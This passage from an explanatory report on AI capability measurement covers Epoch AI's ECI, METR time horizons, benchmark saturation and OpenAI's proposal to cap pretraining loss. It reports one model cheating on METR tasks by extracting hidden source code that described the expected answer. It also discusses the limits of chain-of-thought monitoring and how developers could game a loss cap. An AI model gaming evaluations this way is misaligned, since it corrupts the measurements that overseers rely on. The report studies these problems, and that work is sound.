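Krakauer finds signs that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The drop could reflect the arrival of models that specialize in reasoning. But the later group has only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

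The cause of the remaining correlation is also disputed. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Shared training data could also make scores correlate, because most language models learn from overlapping internet text.

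Psychologists have had a similar debate about g. As Krakauer notes, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have thousands of small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60% of them. Any two tests then share many abilities, and their scores correlate at about 0.6.

The cause of the correlation matters a great deal for predictions about new kinds of tasks or models, though not for ranking today's models on tests like those they have already taken. If the correlation is contingent, it will last only as long as developers keep improving everything together. A developer that trained a model for a single purpose could produce one with a low ECI but exceptional ability in its own field, which Epoch AI warns can happen with highly specialized models.

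As Epoch AI argues, Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak, though, since Claudiness is a small factor and a deep common ability could coexist with some specialization.

### What a fitted score means

A capability score has no natural zero or unit, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score of 150 is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but if Epoch AI had set these two reference models at 50 and 30 instead, it would be 67% higher. We can compare differences between scores, because a gain of 10 points has the same effect in the equation anywhere on the scale, though this depends on using this particular S-shaped curve.

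The choice of benchmarks used to anchor a capability scale can change the spacing between models even when it barely changes their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate capability scale to measure how quickly AI prices fall at constant quality. He then removed six of the ten anchor benchmarks because models might have seen their questions during training. The old and new rankings of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998. Yet under one method, the estimated annual fall in log price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38, because the distances between models had changed.

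Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a test score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators don't state their theory. Reporting a model's average score implicitly treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory instead assumes a hidden ability that affects performance on some questions more than others.

These theories can give different scores for the same answers. Suppose a test has two questions of equal difficulty, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5. One model gets only the first question right, and another gets only the second. Both average 50%, but the best-fitting abilities under item response theory are about 0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second, because the steeper question counts for more.

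Whether one factor dominates depends partly on the assumptions researchers make when they analyze the scores. When Kearns assumed a straight-line relationship between ability and scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the 19 tasks share. With an S-shaped relationship and the same models and tasks, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

Other theories don't produce a single ability. Jo and Wilson describe one that represents capability as a list of skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Calculating 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. If one model can only add and another can only subtract, neither dominates the other, so ranking them requires deciding which skill matters more.

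Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is best, but they want evaluators to state and defend the one they use. By that standard, the ECI is more open than a plain average, because Epoch AI publishes the index's equation and acknowledges that one number cannot describe everything a model can do.

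## How much results change when the test tasks change

If one common factor drives most test scores, replacing the tasks should make little difference, and we can check this with measurements of real systems. Changing the tasks could separately affect the order of the models, the speed at which they improve, and the level they have reached. The best-studied case is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

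### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
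2. METR gives the AI model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's fitted chance of success on a task is σ(0.7 × d), where σ is the S-shaped function used for the ECI and d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach two hours. A two-hour task has d = 0 and a 50% chance of success. A 30-minute task has d = 2 and a chance of 80%, and an eight-hour task has d = −2 and a chance of 20%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

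A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model has about an even chance of success on such tasks on average, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

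The method needs a weighting as well as a list of tasks. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. It would count as much as nine if every task had equal weight, and as much as one if every family had equal weight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares statistical models under all three weightings, and describes choosing a weighting as choosing which distribution of prediction problems to average over.

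### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR's first paper on the measure, from March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes and estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks soon became too easy. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, a METR progress report (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could solve almost all of it.

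The next measurements were very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it had too few hard tasks.

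METR published its current version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

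Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single time horizon covering both checkable software tasks and judgment tasks would depend heavily on how many of each the test contained.

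### What a saturated test can't show

The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to locate the model's horizon. Suppose a test contains ten very long tasks and a model solves all ten. A model with a true success rate of 74% would do this about one time in 20, so a perfect result is compatible with a wide range of abilities. It also gives no direct evidence about longer tasks, and the fitted curve may cross 50% at a length far beyond the longest task in the test.

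Saturation also makes the ranking of leading models depend on a few long tasks, because all of those models solve the short ones. METR more often has to estimate how long these long tasks take humans. Small decisions in the analysis also start to matter. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

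Cheating makes the problem worse, because the measurer has to decide what counts as success as well as which tasks to include. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

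*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites evidence of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks and tests a possible remedy. The researchers took questions that the best older models all answered correctly and had an AI judge compare newer models' solutions in pairs. They used the judge's verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. The average squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model had the older models' average ability.

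The remedy doesn't always work. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple average in four of the ten periods tested. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025 because the researchers had calibrated it on models that worked differently. Solutions to easy tasks contain information about harder ones, but the method is least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is when a good measurement would be most useful.

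### A statistical check of METR's chart

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in two ways. Both methods let the effect of a doubling vary with task length. The second also uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty, allowing for similarities between tasks in the same family.

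Both methods show that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test the new methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on them. Both methods had better average scores than a METR-style curve in all 12 combinations of four ways to score the predictions and three ways to weight the tasks. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. All the methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the correction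 mostly affects the earlier part of the chart.

The study also shows that METR's intervals were too narrow for some models on the flat stretch of the curve, because they account for chance but not for uncertainty about the curve's shape. Running a model six times on one task is also a poor substitute for testing it on six different tasks. All of a model's attempts at the same task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

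Nguyen and Fithian ask five questions about whether a time horizon measures what people think it measures:

- Do the tasks represent real work?
- Is one number for each model and one for each task enough?
- Does human time mean the same thing in different tasks, and has anyone measured it well?
- Does human time predict whether AI will succeed?
- Do equal jumps in the horizon mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

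They assume the first three answers are yes and test only the last two. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well overall but only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal increases in human time don't mean the same thing across the whole range.

They also plotted the models' abilities from their item response analysis without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the study's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a general ability scale for its set of tasks than as a measure of human time. That would make it much like the ECI, but labeled in hours and minutes. The longest tasks in the study take about 30 hours, and the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer ones.

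### Levels change the most

METR has also estimated time horizons outside software, and reports similar exponential trends but different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon means very little in areas where the time a task takes humans is only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found such a weak relationship on tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of labor-market tasks.

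In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks, covering 11,891 tasks and 745 agents. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it act. For each task, they took the best agent's success rate, then averaged these rates within each of five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Average of the best success rates |
|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 97% |
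| Programming | 80% |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 71% |
| Research and reasoning, including mathematics | 68% |
| Office and professional work | 57% |

The table shows how much an overall success rate would depend on the mix of tasks. Because the groups contain tests of very different difficulty, we can't conclude from it that AI is worse at office work in general. No single agent achieved these averages, because a different agent may have been best at each task.

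The rule for passing a task can matter even more. One benchmark of legal work has 23 to 194 checks per task. Only 0.17% of attempts succeed if an agent has to pass every check, but 30% of the same attempts succeed if it has to pass at least half. The ranking of the agents hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.975. Krsteski and colleagues tested only five models on this benchmark, but they found similar stability on two other benchmarks with more agents. The passing rule therefore matters much less for ranking agents than for estimating how much legal work AI can do.

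Time horizons also depend on the human completion times used to set the scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

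The largest gaps appear when tasks come from companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents' performance on AI research as uneven. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). An agent that completes just under half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about that length, which is at most a tenth of a working week. The comparison is rough because the models may differ.

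In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons. For matching models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while the two companies' own figures work out to about 12 and 9 minutes.

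These ratios reflect both real differences and measurement problems. METR didn't measure the longer horizons, which Naam extrapolated. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of a company's tasks were impossible as stated, no model could reach 80% at any task length. But even a much smaller gap would mean that a horizon measured on METR's tasks can't simply be applied to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports this conclusion with a different test. None of the six models tested, including the two that lead the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

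### Growth rates are steadier, with exceptions

An error can change every horizon without changing the growth rate. If people took twice as long as METR recorded on every task, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's results fit this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more.

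An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. For example, METR may have recruited stronger experts for harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the horizons of recent models would be understated relative to those of earlier ones. True growth would be faster than METR's chart indicates. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

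*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine learning tasks and relies on language models' estimates of how long they take humans. It assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR allowed some of its human testers to use AI. The analysis concludes that such differences probably affect the time horizons' levels more than their doubling time, but it has no measured human times to check this against.

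METR's own change of tasks had a larger effect. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster one. Two forecasts that started from the same horizon and used these rates would differ by a factor of 1.7 after one year and almost 3 after two.

The evidence across kinds of work is mixed. Krsteski and colleagues found that the best scores rose in all five groups from 2024 to 2026, and that programming improved the most, by 63 percentage points. But scores can't rise much once they approach 100%, so slow growth on an easy benchmark may only mean that models already solve most of its tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. Four months of data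 from one company can't establish a different long-run rate, but they are a reason not to assume that growth on tidy software tasks carries over to messier work.

### Rankings agree overall but not at the top

The most direct evidence about rankings comes from Krsteski and colleagues. They used item response theory to estimate models' abilities from their own collection of results, then compared the resulting ranking with that of Epoch AI's ECI.

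| Ranking | Models compared | Rank correlation with Epoch AI's order |
|---|---|---|
| General | 74 | 0.84 |
| Programming | 56 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | 63 | 0.84 |

The two scales agree strongly, given that different groups built them from different mixes of tests. But they aren't fully independent, since some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, contribute to both. Krsteski and colleagues' data also include METR's results, so agreement between their scale and METR's horizons would be even weaker evidence.

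Krsteski and colleagues' other results seem to give less support to a single ranking. When they ranked the models separately on each benchmark, one factor explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variation, compared with 75% or more in most of the studies described earlier. Part of the gap is an artifact, because most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks and the researchers filled in the missing results with average ranks, which weakens the correlations. When they combined the benchmarks into the five kinds of work, the share rose to about 55%. The true figure is uncertain, but these agent benchmarks probably have less in common than the tests in those studies.

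Two scales can have a high overall correlation and still order many pairs of leading models differently. If scores on both scales follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the scales put about 82% of pairs in the same order. Most of the reversed pairs have similar scores, as leading models usually do.

We can estimate the effect by looking at a group of models with a narrower spread of scores and assuming that the scales' results differ as much for these models as for all the others.

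| Spread of the group's scores, compared with all models | Correlation within the group | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.85 | 82% |
| One half | 0.63 | 72% |
| One fifth | 0.31 | 60% |
| One tenth | 0.16 | 55% |

In the last row, the second scale agrees with the first about which of two models is ahead only slightly more often than chance. The disagreement may be smaller for leading models, because more people test them. But we should still trust the order at the top of a ranking less than the order further down, as the overlapping intervals for the leading ECI scores also suggested.

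Two models with identical scores can have different strengths. Krsteski and colleagues cite research by Yang and Wang, who found that language models with the same overall accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual questions. Either model could therefore score higher if the test used only some of those questions, depending on which ones were chosen.

Changing how a test is run can also reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites evidence that rankings in mathematical reasoning change with the wording of prompts, the random seed and the hardware. It also cites METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, changing the tools and prompts matters much more than switching model versions.

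## Text prediction as a shared yardstick

Benchmarks become obsolete as models improve, and the ranking of similar models can change with the tools and prompts they are given. Text prediction is less vulnerable to both problems. A model needs no tools to predict text, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that prediction scores have held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have not. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed prediction scores as a yardstick that competing developers could share.

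### Prediction and compression

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If that is 20%, the token's negative log-probability is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats. The average over all the tokens in a text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is about as uncertain at each token as someone guessing a coin toss.

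A model that predicts well can also compress well. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender needs only about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total. Conversely, we can treat a compressor that shortens a text to L bits as a predictor that gives the text a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Pachocki therefore uses "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably.

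It is easy to cheat at compression by storing the text in the model. We could prevent this by adding the model's length to that of the compressed file, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so we would again have to choose a reference machine. The usual alternative is to test the model on held-out text, which was not used in training.

The theoretical limit of this kind of prediction is Solomonoff induction. Its total loss on any text is at most about K × ln 2 nats higher than that of any computable predictor with a complexity of K bits. If the best predictor takes a million bits to describe, the excess is at most about 693,000 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per token over ten billion tokens. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, so it hardly matters on a text this long.

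The guarantee describes how close an ideal predictor comes to the best possible score, but it doesn't provide a prior-free way to rank two real models. Each model's probabilities for all texts of a given length sum to 1, so if model P gives one text a higher probability than model Q does, P must give some other text a lower one. Neither model can beat the other on every text, so someone has to decide which texts count.

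### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that the field's many techniques mostly harness that intelligence. OpenAI had tracked this internally since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's codebase. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not gone through the later stages that turn them into assistants and agents.

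| Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

The last row is an extrapolation. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that nobody knows what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky said similarly of the whole chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The scale can rank OpenAI's base models, but we learn what a given level means only by seeing what models at that level can do.

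Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers could exceed the first limit only after reaching a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), suggests why he would limit pretraining in particular. He reports that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even when they write down no reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can't see this ability, and base-model loss may track it better than a benchmark that lets the model think at length.

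On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea more broadly. As The Next Web reported that month, they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which the two said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Perplexity is an awkward scale for this version of the proposal because it has no obvious human level. How well a person guesses the next token of a program is a poor guide to how well they can program.

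Pachocki names four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

1. It is difficult to compare losses across companies.
2. The number is detached from evaluations that people could act on.
3. It ignores progress made outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

Some of a text is unpredictable even in principle, so prediction scores have a floor, and how much an improvement means depends on where that floor is. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 has closed 44% of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if the floor is 0.30.

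### Tokens of different lengths

The first weakness comes partly from measuring loss per token. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.6 with tokens that average 3 bytes. Dividing by the average token length gives both models a loss of 0.2 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits, so they compress the text equally well despite their different losses per token.

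Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Their loss per token is lower for that reason alone, so comparing models by loss per token would place Anthropic's closer to any fixed limit. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, compares 19 models from five families on a standard set of Wikipedia articles and finds that differences in tokenization can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%.

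A change of tokenizer could also distort a single company's series. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, the loss of a model with unchanged predictions would rise from 0.90 to about 0.945. Before 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year, so an uncorrected change of this size would hide about two years of progress.

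These problems are all fixable, because anyone who knows the number of bytes in the test text can convert a total loss into bits per byte. When Davidmanheim objected, several people at OpenAI quickly replied that the adjustment is not hard.

### The choice of text

After the conversion to bytes, the ranking of models still depends on the choice of text. If one model predicts code better and another predicts novels better, the share of code in the test determines which scores higher, just as the weights determined whether system X or system Y ranked higher.

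The problem becomes serious when models learn from different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and data collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed text. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If pretraining at the leading companies has improved in a similar way, much of the progress that a loss curve is meant to track comes from changes in data, which also make the curve hard to interpret. For example, adding more code to the training data will lower a model's loss on code whether or not the model gets better at anything else.

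The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart, because recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data.

The best evidence on the first objection comes from Ivanov, who measured the losses of open-weight models on three mixes of text: code, web pages and miscellaneous material. Each mix combined three datasets, all dating from after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, though losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as well. Results on broad mixes therefore seem to agree, much as averages of many benchmarks do. OpenAI's test set is closer to an individual dataset, because it comes from a single company's codebase.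 Ivanov's result makes Ord's objection less worrying, but it can't rule out that OpenAI's models became specialized in code like OpenAI's.

A shared text would make it easier to compare different companies' models, but it would have to stay secret, because a published text soon ends up in training data. At present each company uses its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a dataset to test every company's models. The third party would then be choosing the prior, and the companies would settle the matter in practice by agreeing to use it, as they would by agreeing on a reference machine.

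Even with an agreed text, the average loss doesn't show which tokens improved. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether a program works. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90% and nothing else changes, its average loss falls by ln 9 / 100, or about 0.022 nats. That change could turn a poor programmer into a good one. Raising the probability of every token by 2.2% of its previous value lowers the loss by the same amount, but might go unnoticed.

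### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, which is about seven times faster. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

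Benchmark scores did not speed up when loss did, though they should have if loss and general capability were two measures of the same thing. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, but finds no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that progress in this skill could raise benchmark scores while base-model loss barely moves.

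*Don't Worry About the Vase* gives it some support by noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between them must then have come from other sources, mainly later training and the shift to reasoning models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simple explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier decline was steadier.

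### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of loss and capability. The capability scores come from AECI, an internal Anthropic index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
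| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 22 points. Both AECI and Epoch AI's ECI give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. If their units are also similar, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o1 and o3 but scores lower than both. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

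The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The index has a weighting of its own, so these figures don't prove that it is right and loss is wrong. A mix of tests with fewer reasoning problems would probably narrow the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But Kaplan's objection is hard to answer when the aim is to measure optimization power, because base-model loss measures what a network has learned about text, and a network can learn to use that knowledge to reach goals without its base model changing.

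### Progress at a fixed loss

How much this matters depends on how fast models improve when their base-model loss stays the same. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These were all the models that had an ECI score and an available base model, except for one that was too large for the machine. The method was as follows:

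1. Measure each base model's loss and adjust it for differences in tokenization.
2. Fit a linear equation that predicts the ECI score from this loss and from the date when the finished model came out.
3. Read off the effect of the date, which is how much the score rises per year among models with equal loss.
4. Divide this by the yearly gain of the best open-weight reasoning models.

The equation explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If a cap had held base-model loss constant for two years, these models would have gained about 14 points instead of 27.

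Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result transfers to the leading companies' closed models, which he considers far from certain. Simple changes to the method made little difference. Restricting the data to one developer made a larger difference, but the main estimate stayed within the wider error bars.

The estimate could be too low for predicting progress under a cap on loss. The effect of the date includes everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, when developers were free to improve pretraining too. Under a cap, they would have more reason to put money and researchers into the later stages of training. The sample also includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart, and their 22-point gap is about three times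 what Ivanov's rate would predict. Another invention on that scale would make a fixed loss even less effective at limiting progress. But the estimate could be too high if later training runs into diminishing returns when the base model stops improving.

### What a limit would change

A measure can work well when people only observe it but fail once it is used to set a limit. Developers ordinarily want a low loss, but a cap on capability measured by loss would give them a reason to raise it, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur in the text.

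A less conspicuous trick would be to mix the model's predictions half and half with random guessing over all tokens. This halves the probability of almost every correct token, which adds nearly ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. A model at 0.70 would then score about 1.39, much worse than GPT-3.5. But the mixing doesn't change the model's ranking of the tokens, and the developer could quickly undo it.

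Auditors could catch cheating this crude by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or change its tokenizer in an odd way, for good technical reasons. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the score by adjusting how they train a model or how they format the test. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most plausible metrics, as long as nobody sabotages it deliberately.

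Kaplan's other worry is that a cap would work as intended and push developers toward reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as calling potentially "a more dangerous path". Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* lends this some support, warning that a model with apparently good values can learn to bend its reasoning when training pushes it hard enough toward difficult objectives. But the essay also gives a reason to limit pretraining, since better base models can do more without written reasoning that a monitor could read. So the disagreement is partly about whether it is harder to oversee a model that does more reasoning without writing it down or one that training has pushed harder toward its goals. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan offers a measurement that would settle this.

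Under a cap, companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Someone could steal these methods while the agreement held, and if it ended, a company could apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

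Kaplan would rather combine several measures. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people worry about, but each needs its own test tasks and so its own weighting.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless favor adopting Pachocki's proposal, though they rank it below other ways of slowing AI development. A loss is a concrete number, which makes it harder to game than a rule requiring companies to write a convincing safety case. They think that missing the progress made after pretraining makes the cap incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. Two of the proposal's four weaknesses, the unknown floor and the lack of a link to practical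 evaluations, hardly trouble Larsen and colleagues, because these make it difficult to say at what level a limit should start, and they think development should slow down now.

Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to judge compliance. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one, and according to The Rupture Brief, neither does Altman and Brockman's. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. In September, Pachocki had called for safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

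## What this means for danger thresholds

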